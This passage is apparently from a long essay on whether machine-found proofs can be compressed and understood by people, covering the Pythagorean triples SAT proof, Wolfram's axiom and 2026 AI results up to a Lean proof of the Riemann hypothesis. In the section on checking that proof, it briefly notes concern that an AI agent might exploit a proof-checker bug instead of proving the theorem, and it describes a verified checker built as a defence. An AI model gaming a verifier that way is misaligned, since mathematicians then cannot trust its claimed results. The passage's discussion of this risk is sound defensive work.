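The provers could not solve the problem unaided, but once Benzmüller and colleagues supplied two definitions, one of them the definition of "inductive", they found the lemmas and a short proof by themselves. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) points out that lemmas alone would not help a first-order prover, because the lemma it needs is about all properties and first-order logic cannot express it. The short proof depends on a richer language, so when a proof looks hopeless in its original formal language, it is worth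 trying to explain it in another.

Some statements have no short proof in a given system, no matter what definitions one adds. Aksenov and colleagues cite a theorem by Pavel Pudlák about the claim that a system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols. If the system is consistent and strong enough, any proof of this claim within it is at least on the order of √k symbols long. For k = 10¹⁰⁰, that is roughly 10⁵⁰ symbols. Someone working outside the system can prove the claim in one line by assuming that the system is consistent.

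Aksenov and colleagues also argue that large parts of formal mathematics are hard to compress. Their example is proving that a logical formula is unsatisfiable, meaning that no way of setting its variables to true or false makes it true. For a typical formula, they expect a proof to amount to trying every setting, on the grounds that a radical shortcut would contradict P ≠ NP, the widely held belief that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. But short proofs could exist and still be hard to find, so the argument needs a stronger assumption, NP ≠ coNP. Even that assumption would not mean that a proof has to try every setting, since a proof could take far fewer steps and still be much too long to read.

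### Summaries that leave things out

A short summary of a text always exists if it can be lossy, meaning that a reader can't recover the whole text from it, as they could from a lossless description. For example, "this file proves T" is a lossy summary of any proof of T. The value of a lossy summary depends on which questions a reader can answer with it.

A summary is enough to answer a question if the answer is the same for every text that fits the summary. "The proof treats even and odd n separately" fits the earlier proof that n² + 3n is always even, but it also fits a failed attempt to prove the same about n² + 2n. A reader can tell from this summary how many cases there are, but not whether the argument would still work if the 3 were changed.

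A summary of k binary digits can take at most 2ᵏ forms, so it can settle at most k independent yes-or-no questions. A page of 3,000 characters has about 24,000 binary digits, so it cannot record whether each of a million lemmas needs a certain assumption, unless some rule connects the answers, such as that every lemma about infinite sets needs it.

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, describes a condition, near decomposability, under which people can summarise the parts of a system separately. A system is nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak compared with those inside each part. Each part then behaves almost independently over a short time, and over a long time depends on the other parts only through totals or averages.

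Simon's example is a building with perfect insulation on the outside, good insulation between the rooms and poor insulation between the cubicles in each room. At first the temperature varies from cubicle to cubicle. After a few hours the cubicles in each room are at almost the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ. After several days the whole building is at nearly one temperature. Once the cubicles in each room have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to describe how the building's temperature changes. One thermometer per room would not have been enough to tell which cubicle was coldest on the first morning.

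A proof is nearly decomposable when few lemmas from one part are used in another. The other parts use only a lemma's statement, not its proof, so the statement plays the same role as the thermometer. If a chapter of 10,000 lines supplies three lemmas to the others, a reader of those other chapters needs only the three statements from it, but no short list is enough if it supplies 3,000. Similarly, Peter Scholze's proof was hard to keep in mind because its parts depended on one another.

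Simon warned that an outline has no place for details that connect a small piece of one part with a small piece of another. He thought we might be largely unable to understand complex systems that are not hierarchic. Bennett's extreme example starts with a meaningful text in binary digits and a random string of the same length. A third string has a 1 wherever these two differ and a 0 wherever they agree. The third string looks as random as the second, and neither has a short description. Together, the second and third strings contain the whole text, but someone who summarised them separately would report only noise.

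Simon expected most complex systems to be hierarchic, because hierarchies are easier to build. He imagined two watchmakers who make watches of 1,000 parts each and are interrupted about once every hundred parts. One has to start again after each interruption, while the other builds stable units of ten parts and loses very little work. By Simon's rough estimate, the first takes about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch. An AI that proves a lemma, has the kernel check it and then builds on it also works in stable units, so its proofs should have some hierarchy. A program that searches through billions of cases has less need for hierarchy.

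### Two hundred terabytes about Pythagorean triples

Three natural numbers a, b and c form a Pythagorean triple if a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. Ronald Graham offered $100 for settling whether it is possible to colour every natural number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proves that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

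A computer can check a colouring of the first 7,824 numbers in a second, but the impossibility proof has to rule out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings of the first 7,825. A 19-line program turned the problem into a logical formula with one variable per number. Other programs split the formula into a million cases, split each case again, and found a contradiction in every one. This took 800 processor cores about two days and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes, which a checking program confirmed. Heule and colleagues write that, from a human point of view, proofs of this kind are "a giant heap of random information".

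The proof is far from random in Kolmogorov's sense, because a few short programs generate all of it. Heule and colleagues give figures for several ways of storing it:

| What one stores | Size | Processor time to recover the full proof |
|---|---|---|
| The full proof | almost 200 terabytes | none |
| The same proof, compressed | 14 terabytes | decompression only |
| The list of cases | 68 gigabytes | about 13,000 hours |
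| The 19-line program and the solving programs | a few files of code | about 35,000 hours |

Smaller versions take longer to unfold, and logical depth describes this trade-off. The figures don't prove that the proof is deep, because a faster short program may exist. The smallest version is also no easier to understand than the largest.

Heule and colleagues found a partial explanation. Swapping red and blue throughout makes no difference, so they could fix the colour of one number, and they chose 2,520. The computation then showed that 2,304 of the 6,492 numbers that belong to a triple keep the same colour in every valid colouring up to 7,824. Among them, 5,180 and 5,865 share one colour, while 625 and 7,800 share the other. Both pairs form a triple with 7,825 (5,180² + 5,865² = 625² + 7,800² = 7,825²), so it can have neither colour.

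This is a good lossy summary. It explains in two equations why the colouring fails at exactly 7,825, and anyone with a calculator can check the arithmetic. It leaves out why those four numbers must have those colours, for which Heule and colleagues could offer only the computation.

### Tables of chess endings

An endgame table lists every chess position with a given set of pieces and the result of best play from each. A program builds the table by working backwards from checkmate. It marks the positions in which one side is mated, then those from which the other side can force such a position in one move, and so on until it finds no new positions. Complete tables exist for up to seven pieces. The rules of chess and this procedure fit on a few pages, so the tables have a short description, but it doesn't help a player choose a move during a game.

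How well people can summarise a table depends on the pieces. For king and rook against king, beginners learn a method that wins from almost any position. King, rook and bishop against king and rook is much harder. Players usually call it a draw, which is true of most positions, but in some the stronger side can force a win that takes as many as 59 moves. "Draw" is also a poor guide to real games, because defenders make mistakes. The grandmaster Keith Arkell reportedly won this ending all 27 times he tried. The same procedure builds both tables, so we can't tell from how a table was made whether it has a summary that people can use.

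### Is there no summary, or has nobody found one?

Heule and colleagues left open whether the theorem has a short, readable "mathematical" proof or whether the 200-terabyte division into cases is the best there is. Their proof format allows new definitions along the way, so a much shorter proof could exist even in the same format. They also considered colourings with more than two colours. The shortest proofs might grow so quickly with the number of colours that the general claim, though true, has no proof from the usual axioms of mathematics.

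Bennett describes a similar asymmetry for strings. A short program that prints a string proves that the string is compressible. But in general nobody can prove that a string is random, because some short program might print it after running for an extremely long time. No method can always tell whether such a program will ever stop.

For proofs, a computer could in principle check whether a short one exists. Given fixed axioms and a limit of, say, 100 pages, it could run the kernel on every text up to that length and see whether any of them proves the theorem. In practice there are far too many texts to check. Mathematicians can sometimes avoid the search with a general argument, as Gödel and Pudlák did, but those two results apply to specially constructed statements and particular axioms. Even a complete search that found no proof would show only that no short formal proof exists in that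 system. There could still be a short proof from stronger axioms, or a lossy summary that answers the reader's question.

A single readable proof would show that a short account of the Pythagorean result exists. Years of failed attempts would be evidence that none exists, but the strength of that evidence would depend on who tried and what kind of account they were looking for. Someone may still find a one-page explanation of why 5,180 and 5,865 must have the same colour.

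## When have people managed to understand a machine's proof or strategy?

People usually can't tell in advance whether a machine's proof has a readable explanation, so the best evidence is what happened when they looked for one. The outcomes range from finding a simpler proof within two days to making almost no progress in 25 years.

### Two proofs about Boolean algebra

Boolean algebra is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In 1933 Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations are enough to define it. Under two of them, things can be combined with "or" in any order and grouping. The third, with + for "or" and n(x) for "not x", is n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x. Decades later Steve Winker proved that the answer is yes if every system obeying these equations contains elements c and d with n(c + d) = n(c). In October 1996 EQP, a theorem-proving program by William McCune, proved that such elements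 always exist after searching for about eight days.

McCune's published proof has only about a dozen equations, but some contain deeply nested expressions, and EQP's output included no reasons for choosing them. Bernd Dahn reorganised the proof into a short paper for algebraists in 1998. Louis Kauffman rewrote it in a notation that puts a box around an expression to mean "not", which makes repeated parts easier to see. Their versions let a patient reader follow every step. But the key expressions still look like the product of a search, and a reader would struggle to say why anyone should try them.

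Stephen Wolfram had less success with a similar proof. In 2000 he used an automated prover to show that a single equation is enough to define Boolean algebra. The equation is ((a·b)·c)·(a·((a·c)·a)) = c, where a·b means "not both a and b". The proof uses roughly a hundred lemmas, few of which a mathematician would recognise. In *Who Can Understand the Proof?* (2025), Wolfram wrote that nobody, himself included, had made much progress in understanding it in 25 years. His own attempt, which included asking language models for help, did not produce an explanation either.

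Both proofs are chains of equations in much the same language. The Robbins proof is far shorter, and a person had also identified an intermediate goal for it. Readers of EQP's output knew from Winker's work what the program had to derive and why that would be enough to settle the problem.

### The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomial formulas to turn one list of complex numbers into another. Such a map is one-to-one near a point exactly when a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is not zero there. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the whole map.

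Levent Alpöge announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on 20 July 2026. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified it in the proof assistant Isabelle. They note that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work that led to the map. The counterexample is easy to check. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, and the map sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. But the formulas have degree seven, and the determinant of such a map could have about 1,300 non-constant terms. Here they all cancel, for no visible reason.

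A day later Tao published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog, What's new. He rewrote a geometric explanation that others had already found, using little algebraic geometry and as few "miracles" as he could.

His version starts from the multiplication of polynomials. The map sends a linear polynomial L = az + bw and a quadratic one Q = cz² + dzw + ew² to their product LQ, which is a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors. Any of the three can serve as L, with the other two making up Q, so three different pairs give the same cubic and the map cannot be reversed.

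Near any one pair, however, the map should be one-to-one. Tao ensures this by requiring the resultant, a²e − abd + cb², to equal 1. The resultant is zero exactly when L and Q share a root, so this condition rules out a shared root. A small change to the cubic then moves its three roots only slightly, and it stays clear which root belongs to L. The condition also fixes the scale of L and Q, which could otherwise be changed by doubling one and halving the other without affecting their product.

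The pairs now form a four-dimensional space, but no polynomial change of coordinates can turn it into ordinary four-dimensional space. Tao therefore fixes one coefficient of the cubic as well, by requiring ad + bc = 1. A polynomial change of coordinates does turn the remaining three-dimensional space into ordinary three-dimensional space, and in the new coordinates the multiplication map is Alpöge's formula, up to trivial changes. Tao verified this last step by calculation, but had no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it.

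Someone who has followed Tao's construction can rebuild the counterexample without the formula and knows which step is still unexplained. Studying the formula by itself seems to give less understanding. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Phuong use simple properties to explain which products of variables appear in the formula, but they leave the coefficients as an open problem. Tao's construction produces those coefficients.

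### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Square grids give slightly more than n pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the number stays below n¹⁺ᵟ once n is large. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) reports that Thomas Bloom, who keeps the main archive of Erdős's problems, put his name to a paper verifying the disproof. Seven months earlier Bloom had pointed out that ten "solutions" announced by OpenAI were already in the literature.

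The points of a square grid correspond to the numbers a + bi with whole-number a and b, which belong to a number system of degree 2. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample in systems of higher degree, but with a fixed limit on the degree. In a passage from OpenAI's companion paper, quoted on the Substack site vzocca, he recalls that he also thought of letting the degree grow, but that this "is a very scary dynamic and often doesn't work out". The model's disproof did let the degree grow. Tsimerman could therefore identify the new idea precisely as one he had considered and not pursued, an advantage few readers of a machine's proof will have.

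### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI released 377 results on 6 October 2026. The most prominent concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the complex numbers at which it equals zero) determine how irregularly the primes are spread. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the claim that the zeros lie at least some fixed distance from the line of numbers with real part 1. One OpenAI manuscript proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8, and another proves the weaker bound of 11/12. Mathematicians had worked on both for several weeks when the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis superseded them in November.

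The AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis relies partly on techniques that Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn had developed, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Both joined the effort to understand it, which gave that effort a good start. The proof needed no new concepts, although mathematicians had expected that such a proof would. Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". By 19 October, Quanta was describing the proof as unpacked by human experts, unlike other recent AI proofs.

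Four days later, Georgia Tech's *Dunn's Research Contributes to OpenAI's Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* reported that Dunn believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct but was still trying to find out "what makes the model's arguments work" and how far the method could go. An expert who had helped invent the tools could follow the argument in under three weeks and still not know why it worked.

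Other people were already adapting the proof. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) keeps the arithmetic formulas of the 7/8 manuscript, varies its parameters and gets a better bound. The reference list of a later follow-up, *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dates that preprint to 12 October, six days after OpenAI's release. Adapting a proof is normally good evidence of understanding it, but the evidence is weaker here because OpenAI's Codex helped with the drafting and the search for better bounds. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, distinguish between rebuilding a formal proof, rerunning the process that found it and independently reconstructing its argument, and only the last requires anyone to understand the mathematics.

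Ji (2026), in *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ(i)*, set out to write a shorter and more readable proof. It replaces OpenAI's number system with the more familiar numbers a + bi. The proof is shorter mainly because Ji chose a version of the main tool in which certain awkward terms vanish, cited a recent theorem by de Faveri where the argument would otherwise need its own estimates, and treated a single zeta function where OpenAI had treated a family. However, it gives a weaker bound, 599/600, and the strip it proves free of zeros is 75 times narrower than OpenAI's. Readers who have not studied de Faveri's theorem must also take it on trust.

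Some mathematicians used the result without trying to understand its proof. *A conditional bound Λ ≤ 0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) takes the 7/8 bound as a hypothesis and states that nobody examined its proof or formalisation for the paper. The calculation uses the bound only once, as a starting value, so the rest of the argument depends only on the bound's statement.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

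A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "x or y or not z". The task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every condition holds. Trying every setting of n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was the conjecture that every algorithm needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently found algorithms that refute it. The exponent in their running time is at most a constant times n log log n/√(log n), which grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n.

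*A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a Claude model produced the core of the second algorithm without human input, using 14 million tokens of output. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The paper's page on the preprint site Hexagon is labelled "Human understanding: some parts".

OpenAI announced its refutation on 26 October. Two days later, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow listed simpler proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Both had aimed for simplicity instead of the best bound, and Fortnow advised readers to start with O'Donnell's. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary, self-contained proof of 18 pages. In *An elementary refutation of ETH*, Cook (2026) quotes them as saying that the main ideas were their own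 but that they had used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore approaches.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) explains in one sentence that the gain comes from working in levels, each of which squares the number of nodes in a network and cuts the exponent by a constant factor. Starting from two nodes, k levels produce a network with n = 2 to the power 2ᵏ nodes. If each level divides the exponent by √2, then k levels divide it by √(2ᵏ), which equals √(log n). This is why √(log n) appears in the running time and why the saving grows so slowly.

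People could soon answer questions that the original papers had not addressed. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used OpenAI's choice of parameters to work out the input size at which its algorithm stops trying every possible setting of the variables. Even the faster of its two versions still tries them all on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store. Szeider could predict this behaviour without running the algorithm.

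The simpler proofs differ from summaries because a reader of Mazor and Pass learns why the hypothesis is false, but not necessarily how OpenAI's or Anthropic's algorithm works. For a mathematician, that is usually no loss and may be a gain. It would be a serious loss for someone responsible for a large program already in use, because they could understand a simpler program that does the same job and still not understand the faults in their own.

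People also had to work out the consequences, since hundreds of results about the difficulty of other problems had assumed ETH. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) rebuilt many of them on an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) of 1990. SH rules out algorithms whose exponent is n¹⁻ᵋ for some fixed ε above zero, and the new algorithms are not that fast. The old results survive with slightly weaker exponents. For 3-SAT problems that can be drawn in the plane without crossings, for example, ETH had ruled out every exponent that grows more slowly than √n, while SH rules out exponents of n to the power ½ − ε. The repair used only the running times of the algorithms that refuted ETH.

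### Measuring what people learn from a machine

These cases rely on experts' reports of their own understanding, which are not very reliable. In the 1980s the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning, the last of which is a stricter test. A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data, and the strong criterion if it also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. To meet the "ultra-strong" criterion, it must also teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would after studying the same data alone.

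Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, tested whether students could understand a rule learned by Metagol, a program that learns logical rules from examples. The task used an invented chemistry so that students couldn't rely on prior knowledge, and the hidden rule had the structure of a family relation. Students who saw only the examples did not work out the rule, but they could apply it correctly once they had Metagol's version. Some rules are evidently hard for people to discover but easy to use once a machine has found them.

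In another experiment the same researchers asked students to work with short logic programs, some of which contained a helper concept that the machine had invented but not given a meaningful name. How well the students understood a program depended on whether it contained such a concept, as well as on how complex it was. The hundred unfamiliar lemmas in Wolfram's proof pose the same difficulty on a larger scale.

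Explanations can also make people perform worse, even when they are correct. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021), in *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning*, taught people a simple two-player game equivalent to noughts and crosses, with or without rules that a machine had learned. Some rules made people play better than those who practised without help, and others made them play worse. Ai and colleagues attribute the difference to a "cognitive window", meaning that a rule helps only if it is simple enough for a person to take in and takes less mental work to apply than the method they would otherwise use.

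Schut and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach chess experts something that no person knew. They studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. They looked for directions in its internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it chose from inferior ones. They counted a direction as a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero improved after training on positions that illustrated it, and if the direction was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

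Four top grandmasters then solved a set of puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for a second set, and solved a third set without help. All four scored higher on the third set than on the first, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Each set had only 12 or 16 puzzles, so the smallest gain was a single puzzle. Since there was no comparison group, practice or an easier final set could explain part of the improvement. The grandmasters also saw only good examples, with no explanation in words. If they learned something, they may have learned to recognise a pattern without being able to describe it or say why it works.

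### What the successes have in common

| Machine's result | Did experts know the ingredients? | Time to a readable human account | What was still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbins problem, 1996 | The symbols, but not the expressions | About two years | Why those expressions work |
| Wolfram's axiom, 2000 | The symbols, but few of the lemmas | None after 25 years | Almost everything |
| Jacobian counterexample, 2026 | Yes, after translation | One day | Why the last change of coordinates exists |
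| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | Yes | About two weeks | Why the method works and how far it goes |
| Refutation of ETH, 2026 | Enough for an elementary proof | Two days | Parts of Anthropic's original version |

Familiar ingredients seem to be the best predictor of success in these five cases, although five are too few to test this. Length seems to matter less. The quasi-Riemann proof is a full research paper in a technical field, yet experts got much further with it in weeks than anyone has got with Wolfram's hundred lemmas. They already had names and uses for its ingredients, as chess masters do for common arrangements of pieces. Ingredients may not look familiar at first, though. Those of the Jacobian counterexample became familiar only after someone found the right translation.

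Most of these readers could not question the author of the proof. The OpenAI model behind the October results was unreleased, and its notes were a poor substitute. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses an OpenAI proof that extends his 2016 theorem. He presumed that the proof was correct, expected to need time to digest it, and found the accompanying reasoning document "interesting but opaque". Several readers, including Tao, asked a different AI about the text of a proof.

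Experts can sometimes check a proof without being able to explain it, even when people wrote it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls how his adviser gave him Johan Håstad's handwritten proof of the switching lemma in 1985. Fortnow checked every step over many hours, but when his adviser asked for the intuition, he "had nothing". He came to understand the lemma years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it. He also gave up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, despite hearing its authors explain it.

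Every clear success has a reusable idea. Tao's account relies on multiplying polynomials, and the 3-SAT algorithm relies on a repeatable step. But people often recognise such an idea only after they have digested the proof, so Wolfram's proof may still contain one.

These cases don't give a success rate, because people tend to write about a machine's proof when the problem is famous or the explanation is pleasing. Wolfram published an account of failing to understand one, but few people do. Experts also chose which results to work on. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis was one of 377 results that OpenAI released on the same day, and it attracted the people who had invented its tools. A fairer test would be to draw 20 of the 377 at random and ask specialists a year later which ones they could explain, rebuild and adapt.

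## How far has the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis been compressed and understood?

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. Unlike OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof, it came without a paper, only Lean code of about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Within five days, some of his colleagues had produced a version less than a hundredth as long. By early December, mathematicians had a clear outline of the argument, but apparently no complete written account that experts had vouched for.

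### What the proof establishes, and who checked it

The zeta function is zero at every negative even number (−2, −4, −6 and so on). Mathematicians call these zeros trivial, and the Riemann hypothesis is that all the others have real part ½. OpenAI's October result had shown only that none has a real part above 7/8. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can be from its expected value. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the standard estimate of that number is off by at most about 1.1 million. Alpöge and Claude also proved the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe how the primes divide among sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, … and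 3, 7, 11, 15, ….

Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard posted four questions to ask about any Lean proof written by AI. Torres (2026) lists them in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*: whether the Lean statement expresses the intended theorem, whether all the files compile, whether they prove that theorem, and whether the proof depends on a bug in the kernel. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four in the proof's favour in one day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but the statements about L-functions were new. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that no machine can judge whether such statements express what mathematicians mean.

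The question about kernel bugs had become more pressing that year. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, including Lean's kernel. Some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent do this without being asked, but spent part of a summer's leave on a new checker, con-leche. It comes with a formal proof, assuming set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof.

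*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports running con-leche, an independent proof checker, on an exported copy of the proof, a 62-gigabyte file that contains no runnable code. Con-leche accepted the proof in three and a quarter minutes on 64 processor threads. Another independent checker, nanoda, took 28 minutes on 80 threads. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo, which found no errors and confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

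### Why the counts differ

*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the files, gives the proof's exact length as 17,374,215 lines, or about 99 lines per file. Luke Sernau, the Anthropic researcher who led the rewriting, put it at about 15 million. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a report for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, quotes Sernau's figure and also uses 17.4 million and 14.7 million. These last two figures differ by about 15 lines per file. Since only one file contains comments, blank lines could account for most of the difference.

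For the two shorter editions, Jay separates lines of code from the total, which includes comments and blank lines:

| Version | Lines of code | All lines | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpöge and Claude's original | probably about 15 million | 17.4 million | 175,187 |
| Sernau's readable edition | about 300,000 | 477,000 | 801 |
| Sernau's compact edition | about 76,000 | 113,000 | 792 |

Jay's headline figure, a saving of more than 99.5%, counts every line of the original but only the lines of code in the compact edition. Counted that way, the proof shrank by a factor of about 230. Counting all lines in both versions gives a factor of about 150.

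The page counts are much less reliable. Alpöge's announcement mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, and Torres repeated the figure on 23 November. That same day Alpöge said on X that it had been a joke. 自由時報's *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper report, adds that he had expected mathematicians to see the humour. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him as writing "I find big number extremely hilarious". He had decided he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, so he had aimed for length. Landymore puts the real figure at 60,000 pages, but readers cannot check either number because Alpöge chose to release only the Lean code.

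The joke still had some influence after he explained it. On 26 November Jay divided 14.7 million lines by 250,000 pages and concluded that the compact edition would fill fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. With Landymore's 60,000 pages, the same arithmetic gives about 310. Neither estimate reliably predicts the length of a future paper, because a paper can cite a known theorem in one line, while a Lean proof must also prove the theorem unless Mathlib already does.

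### From 17 million lines to 76,000

The first attempts to shorten the proof came from outside Anthropic. According to Jay, volunteers on a project called rh-trim looked for dead code, meaning definitions and lemmas that the final theorems never use. An automatic tool can find these by tracing everything the final theorems rely on, directly or indirectly, and marking the rest for deletion. This method could remove at most about 8% of the proof, and the trimmed version never compiled.

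Such a tool keeps every lemma the proof uses, however roundabout the argument. If a proof takes forty steps where three would do, the tool keeps all forty. The small saving therefore showed that little of the proof was unused, but it was not evidence that the theorem needed anything like 17 million lines.

The rh-trim volunteers also estimated that the final argument takes up 6.6% of the proof. The rest builds the tools for that argument, including established mathematical theories that nobody had yet written in Lean. A number theorist who knows those theories could skip most of this material, just as Thurston's specialists skip what they already share. But the final argument would still be more than 1.1 million of the 17.4 million lines, and reading it at ten seconds a line would take over a year and a half of full-time work.

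Sernau, several colleagues and Claude posted their rewritten proof on 25 November. Sernau said he could not reveal much about the method, but Jay quotes his outline. He expanded the definitions to get one long, flat proof, looked for places to simplify it, and then reorganised the result into new definitions and lemmas. This let him make simplifications that spanned several files.

Those boundaries matter because they can hide redundant steps. Suppose one file splits a sum into two halves and proves a bound for each. A second file packages the halves as a new object, and a third takes the object apart to recover the original sum. Each file depends on the one before, so a search for dead code finds nothing to delete. When someone expands the definitions, the packaging and unpackaging appear side by side and both can be deleted. But Sernau can hardly have expanded everything, because even one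 theorem can become far too long to store, so he and Claude must have chosen how many layers of definitions to expand.

Some parts needed new arguments. Sernau gave the example of removing everything to do with Vandiver's conjecture, which concerns number systems built from the roots of 1. The compact edition is therefore partly a different proof. A mathematician who studied it would learn why the Riemann hypothesis is true but might not learn how Alpöge and Claude first proved it.

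Claude wrote all of the Lean code and its documentation, while the researchers gave directions and suggestions. An English summary written by an AI would call for caution, because the AI can leave out a necessary step without the reader noticing, but the kernel rejects a formal proof with a missing step. Rubinstein checked the compact edition and found that its theorems are identical to the originals and that six kernels accept it. Compressing one formal proof into another is in this respect an unusually safe job to give an AI, although the kernel does not check whether the new version is easier to understand.

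The compact edition is unlikely to be the shortest possible. A programmer, jychang, commented that he had been working on his own version with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, using one agent and a $100 ChatGPT plan. He had reached 35,000 lines and thought he was about 70% done. At that rate his version would be about 50,000 lines long, though the remaining 30% may have been the hardest.

Sernau's team also made the readable edition, which has about four times as much code, plus extensive documentation and navigation guides. The longer text is evidently better for understanding the proof. But an ordinary 12-core computer can build the compact edition in one or two hours, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine.

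When Sernau posted *grh-lean*, the repository that holds both editions, he stated that only machines had checked the proof. No mathematician had read it through, and no paper accompanied it. Almost certainly, no mathematician had read it through by 5 December, ten days later. At ten seconds a line, one person would have had to read for 21 hours a day to finish even the compact edition's 76,000 lines of code. Several people could have read different parts by then, but none of them would have seen how all the parts fit together.

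### What the guides explain

Readers who want to follow the argument have so far had to rely mostly on guides that others wrote within days of its release. The most concise is Naskręcki's *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated atlas that summarises the proof in three steps.

The argument concerns a sum over the primes and their powers. For a number y, each power of a prime p up to y contributes log p times a factor that shrinks to zero as the power approaches y. Subtracting the expected total leaves a remainder. Each zero of the zeta function with real part β adds a wave to this remainder, and the wave's height grows roughly like y to the power β. If every non-trivial zero has real part ½, the remainder never grows faster than √y. A single zero with real part 0.6 would eventually produce much larger waves. When y is 10¹⁰⁰, they would be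 10⁶⁰ high, up to a constant factor, while √y is 10⁵⁰.

The first step in the atlas, the difficult one, bounds such remainders. The proof combines several of them with positive weights, so that the waves from a given zero cannot cancel. It then shows that the combination stays below x^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε can be as small as one likes. It shows this only for x in certain windows, which run from some number Y to Y^(3/2), with Y as large as one likes.

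The second step uses that ceiling to rule out any zero with real part above ½. Such a zero would produce a wave that rises as well as falls, and in a late enough window the wave would break through the ceiling, so the proof needs no matching floor. The third step uses the fact that for every non-trivial zero with real part β there is another with real part 1 − β. A zero with real part below ½ would therefore have a partner with real part above ½, which the second step rules out. All the non-trivial zeros must then have real part exactly ½.

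A reader of this outline would know what the proof has to establish and why that is enough. Someone who has taken a course in complex analysis could probably fill in most of the last two steps. The outline does not explain why the ceiling holds. Naskręcki lists the tools for that step, including chains of about √x theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another with a different kind of symmetry. Without knowing how the tools fit together, a reader cannot explain why the windows end at Y to the power 3/2 or what would go wrong if they were longer.

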